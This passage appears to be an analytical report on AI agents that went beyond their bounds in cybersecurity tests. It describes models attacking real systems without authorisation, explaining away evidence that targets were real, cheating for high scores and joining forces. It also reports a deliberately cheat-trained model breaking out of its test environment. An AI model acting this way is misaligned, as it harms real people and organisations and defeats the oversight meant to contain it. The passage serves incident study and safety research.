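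Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it gave more weight to the models' behaviour and blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems that it had already described in reports on earlier models. These problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because three models in similar situations behaved differently. One carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real system, another convinced itself again that everything was a simulation, and the newest stopped.

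AISI's incident makes it even harder to blame every incident on a mistaken connection, because AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). They took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, so a recent, public example did not prevent another.

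Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. Alignment researchers have long worried about something like it. A study of how AISI set up its tests could have shown that the agents had internet access, but somebody would still have needed a reason to think that access was dangerous.

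| Contributing cause | Where | Did people foresee it? | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat to get a high score | OpenAI | Yes, from much simpler systems | Training records |
| Separate agents join forces | OpenAI | Only in general terms | One team's observations in May |
| No monitoring of the tests | OpenAI | It needed no theory | An interview or questionnaire |
| Internet access by mistake | Anthropic | It needed no theory | Testing the connection |
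| Agents do harm with permitted access | AISI | Yes, from reports on earlier models | Supervised trial runs |

Foresight and ordinary error are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because careless training can produce the behaviour that safety researchers fear. In April 2026 Anthropic paused changes for about a month to its training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including some that a model could pass by cheating and some that didn't work. Staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about such faults as false alarms.

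To see what these faults could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that cheating during training can lead to much worse behaviour, at least in simulation, though Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause of the real incidents. Safety researchers have explained why faulty training tasks matter. A study of current practice could measure how many of these tasks other companies use and how often their staff ignore the warnings.

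The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and now wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If the logs also included false alarms and near misses, outsiders could begin to measure how often warnings from theorists or engineers turn out to be right.
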